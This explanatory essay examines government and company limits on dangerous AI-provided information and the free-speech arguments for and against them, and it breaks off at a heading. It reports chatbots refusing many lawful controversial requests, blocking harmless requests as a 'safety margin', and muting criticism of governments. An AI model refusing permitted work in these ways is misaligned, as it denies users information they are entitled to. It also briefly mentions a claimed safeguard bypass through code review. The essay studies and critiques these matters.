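# Government limits on dangerous information from AI, and how to write them to resist abuse

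## What can be restricted, and who does the restricting

AI chatbots learn from very large collections of text, some of which covers science and engineering that a few people could use to cause mass harm. Dangerous information means knowledge that gives someone the practical means to do this, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build them already withhold some of this knowledge. AI companies, civil liberties groups and lawyers disagree about whether governments should require them to do so, and about how to write such a rule so that a dishonest or incompetent government cannot misuse it.

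A user might ask a chatbot for help growing a virus that infects humans. The user may work on vaccines or may want to start an epidemic, and the request could be worded the same way in either case. A company or a government can restrict four things: the text the model learns from, the publication of the model, the answer it gives, and who is allowed to ask.

### Four places to withhold information

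Developers can first restrict dangerous information when they assemble the training data, months before anyone uses the model. A model trained on almost no virology can provide little information about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter on this principle, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. They had a language model list key terms from some 24,000 biology documents, then searched the training text for those terms. Any document containing at least two went to a classifier, a small program trained on expert-labelled examples to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology, and they removed documents that scored above a threshold. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total.

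Makers of specialised biology models have used the same method on genetic data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Under a law requiring this, developers would have to delete a category of material before training, an official would have to define the category, and somebody would have to inspect the data. Even then, a user could paste a scientific paper into the chat, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use knowledge supplied that way.

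Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that American frontier companies have traditionally kept their weights private. They sell access through an API, a connection that carries customers' requests to the company's own servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The user could ask a private copy the virus question, with no company watching and with the safeguards trained away. The developer could not recall that copy, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

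A government that wants to stop publication has to act beforehand, by banning the release or requiring a licence for it. Lawyers call a legal ban on communicating something, imposed before anyone has communicated it, a prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) counts limits on open release as prior restraints, along with limits on API access and government classification of AI research. Such limits are a real possibility. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to such bans, described talk in the United States of barring the use of Chinese AI models there.

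If the weights stay on the company's servers, the company can restrict what the model answers. It can train the model to refuse, or it can add an output classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The American company Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how its safeguards look, described its own system in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same rerouting for certain requests about cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Two months later it loosened the restrictions and reported about 85% fewer biology reroutings in its own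 tests, but virology stayed blocked, so the virus question would still go to the weaker model.

A government could order companies to block a list of topics, or forbid them to sell a chatbot that fails a specified test. Either way, someone has to write down what counts as dangerous. Anthropic does this in a set of rules called the classifier's constitution, which staff rewrote over several weeks with advice from inside and outside the company. Under a legal order, an official would write such rules, or at least approve them.

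Finally, a company can restrict who may ask. If the person with the virus question runs a vaccine laboratory, the company may well want to help. The usual way is trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities or answers that the public does not get. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed use. OpenAI also restricts one entire life-sciences model to eligible organisations, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1, for the public, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted users in security and the life sciences, as the same model with different safeguards.

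To control access by law, a government would have to order identity checks or specify who needs a licence. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required foreigners to have a licence to use two Anthropic models. Anthropic then cut off everyone's access to them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### Means and opinions

Opinions, falsehoods and insults can hurt or mislead people, sometimes badly, but they differ from dangerous information because they do not make anyone more able to build a weapon. The useful measure is uplift, meaning how much more likely someone is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with other sources alone. A chatbot provides no uplift by praising a terrorist, but it might provide a great deal by giving working instructions, however politely worded.

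People easily confuse information that gives someone the means of mass harm with beliefs that seem dangerous. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines a law against selling chatbots that fail safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover detailed weapons instructions, "dangerous conspiracy theories" and encouragement of self-harm. Only the weapons instructions give anyone the means of mass harm. A conspiracy theory is a belief about the world, usually a false one, and an official who can ban dangerous theories has to decide which ones are dangerous. Part of the problem is that someone drafting a law could put all three categories under "safety" without any bad intent.

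Companies mix the categories too. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt reviewed the policies of six major chatbots and found that all six had rules on disinformation, misinformation and hate speech, and that these rules were too vague to meet international human rights standards. A user whose request is refused may not know which kind of rule was applied.

A limit on what chatbots output can also be a limit on people, even though users can still type whatever they like. Brown argues that freedom of expression, as both Europeans and Americans understand it, includes a right to receive information, whoever or whatever supplies it. On one reading, Brown adds, this right also obliges governments to keep citizens well informed, which might even require some regulation. The right does not by itself settle which rules are acceptable. It applies to virology as well as to politics, so the reason for treating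 the two differently has to come from the harm the information could do.

The distinction is hard to apply, even for someone who accepts it. Vaccine research is the clearest example. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so much of what they need to ask about a virus is also what someone planning to kill with it would ask. Medicines raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. The company also notes that sophisticated bad actors know about this overlap and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

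Security testing is arguably worse, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order was based on a supposed bypass of the company's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Defenders make that request every day, but an attacker could also make it to find flaws to exploit.

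A history student who asks how the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme wants to know about secrecy, institutions and broken treaties, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. But a book on the subject shares much of its vocabulary with the material a filter is meant to catch. The strict word list of O'Brien and colleagues would probably have removed it from the training data, along with plenty of ordinary biology. A sufficiently technical history could also contain a few pages that do give practical help, in which case the line between what to restrict and what to allow would fall within a single book.

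In all these cases, the topic alone is a poor guide. The risk depends on how detailed the answer is, what the person could find elsewhere and what they intend to do, and a classifier can assess only the first of these at all well. Companies deal with this by blocking extra requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Laws have a related problem. The harder a line is to state, the more discretion the law leaves officials to decide what it covers and against whom to use it.

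### Company policy, pressure, agreement and law

A user who gets no answer to the virus question sees the same result whether the company decided on its own to withhold the answer, was pressured to by an official, had promised the government it would, or was required to by law.

Most restrictions so far are company policies, such as Anthropic's block on virology, which no statute required. A company can drop such a rule whenever it likes, and a customer who dislikes it can try a competitor. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US Constitution protects the company's choices of training data and guardrails as a form of editorial control.

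Officials use informal pressure, often called jawboning, when they make a company suppress content through threats or requests, without a legal order. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, describes a letter that Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent to AI developers. FIRE reads the letter as a warning to every developer that a single politically sensitive answer could bring a government investigation. If a company gives in to such a letter, a court has nothing to review except the letter itself. Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. Officials from both major parties have therefore been accused of jawboning.

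Recent federal agreements with AI developers are voluntary but have stated terms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. In September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed separate commitments on audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but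 that nobody had announced a way to enforce them. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is unclear how voluntary the access framework is. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was publicly calling on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. The export order against Anthropic was still in force that day; MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) dates from 1 July. We don't know whether the order influenced Meta, but a request carries some pressure when it comes from an office that has just shown it can take a competitor's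 product off the market. Secrecy makes the framework harder to judge. The administration finalised it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the public still could not read it. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system.

A legal order is the only form of restriction that a company breaks the law by ignoring. It may be a statute, a regulation or a directive to a single firm, like the one in June. Its legal force makes it the most powerful form, but it is also the easiest to contest, because a named person has to issue it under a stated authority and a judge can examine whether that authority exists. Rules can also come from a company and a government together. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes an access programme for life scientists that the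 company is setting up "in partnership with the US government". A biologist who is refused access may find it hard to tell whether the company or the state made the decision.

### Three positions

Some people argue that governments should require companies to withhold some knowledge because it could let a few people kill very many. Others argue that people have a right to learn what they like from any source, and that the law should punish harmful acts rather than learning. A third group argues that whoever writes a rule, whatever it restricts or protects, should assume that a bad government will use it. By this they mean a government that would silence critics, punish opponents or reward friends, or one too incompetent to use the power well.

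The third position is compatible with either of the others, and some parties combine positions. Vagle thinks it's unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include free speech protections. In its statement complaining about the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

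## The case for restriction: some knowledge lets a few people kill many

People who want governments to restrict some knowledge usually agree that knowledge is generally good, but they argue that a few of the exceptions are deadly enough to justify a law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these exceptions a name in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of spreading it, when that information may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes propaganda, lies and bad medical advice.

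Information can be hazardous in several ways. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. An idea can be dangerous even without the details, because a skilled person who learns that a fission bomb is possible may work out the rest alone. Even published information can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it. An attacker has to search through many possible methods for one that will work, and anyone who points out the best options has done part of that search. This last hazard is difficult for AI companies because a chatbot could help an attacker by comparing methods of attack, even if all the information it gave was already public.

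### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which the laws of physics let anyone cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

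In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would spread the secret further. If the US government then banned nuclear physics, some expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and then somebody else would destroy another. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, while in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

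Bostrom thinks it was luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

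Whether a technology reaches that bar depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent in that time that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough to reach the bar. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

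Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. Presumably almost none of them could grow and release a pathogen today. The danger comes from people who both want to kill on this scale and are able to, and a chatbot that taught the skill to anyone who asked would increase their number even if no more people wanted to kill.

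A government could instead try to change what potential attackers want, but Bostrom expects little from this. Nobody knows whether a dangerous new technology would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and Bostrom treats these as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Because of this uncertainty, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

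This arithmetic seems to apply equally well to restrictions on knowledge, though Bostrom doesn't use it that way. Halving the number of people able to attack does no more good than halving the number who want to. If the uncertainty covers four powers of ten, a rule that stopped half of all capable attackers would cut the risk by about 7.5%, and a rule that stopped 99 in 100 would cut it by about half. On this model, a restriction that only inconveniences attackers achieves very little.

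### The price Bostrom names

Bostrom does not think withholding information can solve the problem in general. Other people can rediscover a secret, so censorship is "at best a stopgap measure". A world where nuclear weapons were easy to make would need policing so thorough that the state could stop anyone who began to prepare an attack.

Bostrom calls one form this might take the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device hung around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Even building it and leaving it switched off would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey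 totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on.

Bostrom does not recommend building any of this and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A stopgap may still be worth having, because each month it delays a threat is one less month of risk before somebody develops a defence. The partial measures Bostrom suggests for biotechnology include background checks in some laboratories and limits on access to some equipment and information. People who fear the Panopticon have a particular reason to consider such limits, because after an attack that killed millions, governments would probably demand much more control and frightened voters would let them have it. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project started in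 calm times might prevent a worse one started in a crisis.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he complained that nobody had produced a data series showing such a trend, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that extreme cases make bad law. The post is older than today's AI models, and there can be no data on a catastrophe that has never happened. But a danger that nobody can measure is easy to exaggerate, and Hanson's complaint is a fair reason to ask for evidence about each technology before restricting it.

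### Recipes and reasons

The danger of some speech does not by itself justify a government ban. A pamphlet can persuade people to start a war, yet defenders of free speech have mostly opposed banning such pamphlets. To support a ban on weapon recipes, they need a reason to treat recipes differently.

"A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, defends very wide freedom of speech. But Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way to make nerve gas and wants to publish the recipe, and he thought the state could legitimately stop him.

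Scanlon started from the idea that a legitimate government must treat its citizens as autonomous, meaning that they decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. On his theory, a government may not restrict speech on the grounds that listeners will believe something false, or that they will do harm because a speaker convinced them it was worth doing. Listeners who do such harm have considered a reason and accepted it, so they are responsible for what they do.

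The danger of the nerve gas recipe comes from readers who already want to kill and lack only the means, which the inventor supplies. The recipe doesn't convince them of anything, so the government may count the resulting deaths as a reason for a ban. The government still has to weigh that reason against the ban's disadvantages, because Scanlon's principle only determines which harms may be counted.

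The distinction applies fairly well to chatbots. If a user asks for the best arguments that humanity deserves to die out, the chatbot would answer with reasons, however repellent. If the user asks how to cause human extinction with a virus, a useful answer would supply means. Under the 1972 theory, a government could not ban the "dangerous conspiracy theories" in Étienne Brown's imagined law on the ground that people might believe them.

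Scanlon later gave up the foundation of the theory. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he called it mistaken in important respects. In a passage headed "A rant" in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he asked people to stop talking about autonomy because they use the word for too many different things. He also wrote that his own principle had been "implausibly broad". Taken literally, it would seem to rule out laws against false advertising.

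In his later work, Scanlon begins with what people need from free expression. Speakers need ways to reach others, audiences need information and opinions, and everyone benefits from healthy politics and culture. For any proposed restriction, he asks whether giving the government that power would threaten these interests. He still holds that a government may not ban political speech for misleading voters, but now because people have to make up their own minds about politics, and a government with that power would threaten their ability to do so.

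The 2011 essay does not revisit the nerve gas, but a ban on the recipe looks easy to defend in these terms, because hardly anyone has a good use for it. Restricting virology is harder to defend, because vaccine researchers and curious students have a real interest in learning it, and an official who decides which parts are forbidden could abuse that power. The revised theory makes the risk of abuse part of the test for any restriction, so it gives people who fear a bad government more grounds to object than the original did.

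Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, still builds on Scanlon's original 1972 paper, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. Godfrey-Smith starts with speech that leaves its hearers free to choose. A recipe would seem to qualify because it coerces nobody, but Godfrey-Smith grants that speech can do harm without coercing anyone. Anyone who wants to protect such speech therefore still has to explain why society should tolerate that harm.

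### Libraries and textbooks

Chemistry textbooks and public libraries also provide knowledge that can be used to kill. If the argument justifies restricting chatbots, it might seem to justify removing books from libraries as well.

Bostrom recommends weighing each case. When he wrote *Information Hazards*, the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public. He thought further publicity could still add to the risk, but that doing nothing is often the best response to an information hazard because the information's benefits far outweigh its risks. He adds that clumsy suppression can backfire. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, and it became a bestseller. A general chemistry textbook would be a poor candidate for restriction, because it helps many students and adds almost nothing to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

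A model can do more with published facts than a textbook can. It can combine details scattered across hundreds of papers, suggest why an experiment failed, and answer follow-up questions. A sharper version of the objection overlooks these abilities. It holds that blocking the chatbot protects nobody if the facts are in the library, and that the chatbot could not have learned them if they aren't. A government could restrict a model's help with using the facts and leave the books alone, although the restriction would only be worthwhile if that help made a real difference to an attacker. Researchers have tried to measure this in trials.

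The objection has some force, because the argument applies beyond AI. Bostrom is also suspicious of amateur genetic engineering, and doubts that glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth spreading the skills needed to make them. Anyone who accepts the case for restricting chatbots should probably expect to restrict a few other things too.

### Why a careful company may not stay careful

Companies already withhold some answers without any law, but a government would have difficulty relying on this because a careful company can lose business while everyone else shares the benefit. Suppose a company blocks all questions about virology. A vaccine laboratory gets a refusal and takes its business to a competitor that answers. The risk of an epidemic falls slightly, or perhaps not at all, since an attacker can switch to the competitor too. Every company might prefer that all of them block these questions,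 and each might still do better by answering them.

Bostrom describes the general form of this collective action problem. Appeals for voluntary caution may fail when whoever takes the risk keeps the profit or prestige while everyone shares the danger. In his AI example, developers race to build a machine more intelligent than people, and the leader may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

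Bostrom and colleagues have described a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the danger and go ahead. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

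Companies won't necessarily give in to competitive pressure. A reputation for safety is worth money, and few paying customers want advice on weapons. The business at stake comes mainly from honest scientists whom the safeguards turn away by mistake, so a company can lose less of it by improving its classifiers or vetting those scientists for trusted access. This weakens the argument somewhat, but a company may still be tempted to cut corners when a competitor is ahead.

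A law that applied to every company would stop domestic competitors from winning customers by being less careful, but it would not reach companies abroad. A person who cannot get an answer from an American chatbot may be able to download a Chinese open-weight model. Bostrom mentions the same gap in the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where bad actors could "shop around" for the laxest country.

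### Amodei's case for binding rules

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation of his own industry. He had previously asked for less because, as he explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He warns that a company with a fixed list of requirements could easily devote 95% of its compliance work to things that hardly matter, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy much faster than a legislature can revise a law. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, on the principle that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

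Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. The main reason he gives is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, in his words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A transparency law lets the public learn about such a danger but gives no one the power to stop the release.

Amodei would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful AI models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. He would confine this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines with the essay.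 Amodei adds that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

Amodei's evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. He writes that the risks are "clearly here", and for cyberattacks he can point to an existing model. For biology, he says only that he believes the risks "may soon follow". Yet Bostrom's argument is strongest for biology, because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

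The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. Estimating what a malicious stranger might manage to do with an AI model is much harder than checking whether an aircraft will stay in the air. An order that keeps a chatbot off the market withholds even its harmless answers from would-be users, whereas grounding an aircraft does not restrict what anyone can read.

Restrictions may also favor some companies over others. Anthropic says it will spend substantial money supporting its proposal. It already employs people to test its models, so compulsory testing would probably burden it less than a smaller competitor. Developers of open-weight models might suffer most, since they could not fully comply with an order to reverse a release. Bostrom, who is not opposed to restriction, warns that policies restricting information "have often served special interests". One of his own ideas for biotechnology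 would give a few companies a protected market. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong. An aircraft manufacturer may welcome strict safety rules because they keep out competitors, but inspections still make passengers safer. Amodei would require testing only for models above a certain threshold of computing power, which should exempt most small companies, though not a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier. The government could also use the new power to block Anthropic's own products. But the largest companies could make a great deal of money depending on where the threshold is set and who does the testing, so legislators would be unwise to accept their advice on either without checking it.

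## The case for free access: knowledge should be open and harmful acts punished

Defenders of free access don't usually deny that a few people would like to kill very many others, but they object to stopping those few by giving anyone the power to decide what everybody else may learn. They would rather have the law act when somebody starts to do harm. The oldest part of their argument comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

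### Mill and the corn dealer

Mill argued that officials who suppress an opinion must be sure it is false, and that people who felt sure have often been wrong. One of his examples is Marcus Aurelius, a gentle and thoughtful Roman emperor who persecuted Christians because he believed their religion would break up society. Mill anticipated the objection that governments can also be wrong about taxes and wars but still have to act. He answered that people may act on a belief as long as others remain free to show that it is mistaken, since a government that bans criticism of its beliefs can no longer find out whether they are wrong.

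Mill argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs as much open discussion as the opinion itself. He was answering people who would ban harmful opinions whether or not they were true. His argument applies fairly well to dangerous information. Even when nobody disputes that a recipe for a virus works, officials can misjudge which parts of virology help attackers more than vaccine makers. The virologists who could correct them need to be able to read and discuss the material.

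But if a government bans one recipe, everyone is still free to argue that the ban is foolish, and experts with security clearances could check the government's reasoning. Mill's argument is much stronger against a ban on a whole subject than against a ban on a page of instructions.

Mill also accepted some limits. He thought anyone should be free to write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a person who incites violence by saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In a footnote about the killing of tyrants, he added that the state may punish incitement only if an act has followed and the two are probably connected. In both cases, the topic alone does not determine whether the state may punish the speech. By analogy, a chatbot that explains to a nursing student how anthrax spreads is close to the newspaper. If the user has just named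 a building they want to contaminate, the same explanation is closer to the speech outside the house, though it supplies a means rather than a motive.

### Howard on closed models

While Mill worried about opinions, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, worries about who gets to use a powerful tool. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

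Howard compares an AI model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never do harm with a general-purpose tool. A government that insists on that guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself away from the public and let people use only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

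If AI becomes very powerful, Howard expects everyone who wants power to go after the full model. Some will steal it or bribe an employee, since the weights are easy to copy. Governments and large firms will train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million at 2023 prices. Others will seek jobs at the AI companies or in the government offices that oversee them, and Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. The public would be left with what the companies chose to offer. Howard believes that divisions of power on this scale have historically ended in violence. About six weeks earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued similarly that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

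Howard also thinks that closed models make everyone less safe. He argues that most people are not criminals, and that with full access many would look for threats and build defences. He compares this to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and repair, and cites the view among computer security experts that hiding a system's workings is a poor way to protect it. He quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that if outsiders cannot examine closed models, they may not find the flaws before someone gets hurt.

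Something like the division Howard warned of already exists, since Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. But those users include security and life science workers outside the company, so defenders are better off than Howard feared, even though Anthropic decides who gets access.

The claim about defence is more convincing for software than for biology. A programmer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers within days. A vaccine maker has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to people while the virus spreads.

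Howard considers one future in which AI stops well short of being able to destroy society, and the rules do modest harm by protecting large companies. In another, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and the rules give a few people control of it. He concentrates on the second, but this leaves out the case that matters most here. Someone could learn to grow a pathogen from a model long before AI made a company more powerful than a state. Howard might reply that rules written for that stage would still be in force later, and he warns that bad rules are hard to undo once somebody profits from them.

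The weakest part of the essay is its advice to wait. Howard wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. But three years later, Amodei pointed to a model whose hacking abilities had already disrupted computer security.

### A channel for thinking and learning

Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has said AI may be "the most consequential communications technology since the printing press". Companies are building it into search engines, email and word processors, so a rule about chatbots could soon affect most of what people read and write. Mchangama suggested to Big Think that AI affects "maybe even our freedom of thought", because people now get information through it.

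In a 2024 article for Time, *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, Mchangama and the computer scientist Jules White described asking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian once convicted of obscenity. Both chatbots called Bruce groundbreaking, but neither would give an example of what he had said. The writers concede that people can find much of this material through a search engine or on YouTube, but they fear a future word processor that won't let its user analyse a "harmful" topic at all.

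In a larger test in 2024, Mchangama's think tank gave chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as transgender athletes in women's sports, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. A year later they refused about 25%, as Mchangama reported in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) found that by October 2025 outright refusals had become rare, though some models still added arguments against what the user had asked for.

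That is good for users, and it weakens the more frightening predictions, since companies loosened their own restrictions within two years. But subtler problems remain. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), some of the most widely used models are significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. None of these tests covered weapons, so they don't show whether a narrow limit on dangerous information would do similar damage.

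Mchangama divides the debate, in loaded terms, into "User Empowerment", which treats AI as a neutral tool and blames people who misuse it, and "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks speech before anyone has produced it. Most of the public seems to lean towards the second. In all 33 countries his think tank surveyed, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might, for instance, offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Mchangama answers that democracies must protect some freedoms even from majorities. Mill likewise thought a majority had no more right to silence one person than that person would have to silence everyone else.

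Mchangama and White call AI a potential "exoskeleton of the mind", meaning that it could make anyone who uses it a stronger thinker. If it could do this for students and scientists, it could presumably do the same for someone planning an attack. Defenders of free access therefore can't easily argue that a refusal greatly hinders honest users but doesn't hinder attackers at all, since the information is online anyway.

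### Whether a listener can lose free speech

In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok insulted several Polish politicians. Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, responded that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", as Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reported. Defenders of free access can agree with him, because they are mainly concerned with the person reading the answer. In the FIRE article, Mchangama argues that people keep their right to receive speech even when a machine generates it. Mill similarly thought that a ban on selling opium or poison interfered with the buyer's liberty, and he was less troubled about the seller.

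Étienne Brown examined this argument in the July 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, using two imagined laws. The first, which Brown calls AI Safety, bans selling chatbots that fail safety benchmarks. The second, Political Bias, bans selling a chatbot unless its developer can show that it is politically unbiased and gives a range of views on controversial issues. Brown doubts that chatbots have moral rights, since they arguably lack consciousness, and leaves open whether companies express anything when they train a model to refuse. Users most clearly have speech rights.

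Brown draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information on two interests. Citizens need to be well informed, and they need their fellow citizens to be well informed, because poorly informed people may support harmful policies. If governments serve these interests best by leaving information alone, both laws violate the right, because each withholds something users asked for. If the right obliges governments to improve the information people get, neither law violates it, and the right might even require both.

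Brown doesn't choose between these readings. He concludes that a government can frustrate people's free speech interests without preventing them from saying anything. He also concludes that a safety law that violates their right to free speech might still be justified. Whether a court would strike down such a law is a separate question.

Marciel bases the right on democracy, and for dangerous information that foundation may matter more than the choice between readings. Voters need to know about laboratory accidents and weapons treaties, but hardly anyone needs a virus protocol to vote well. A right based on democracy therefore protects political answers strongly but technical ones rather weakly. Anyone who wants to protect technical answers too has to appeal to the needs of scientists and students, or to Mill's argument about error.

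### Regulating use

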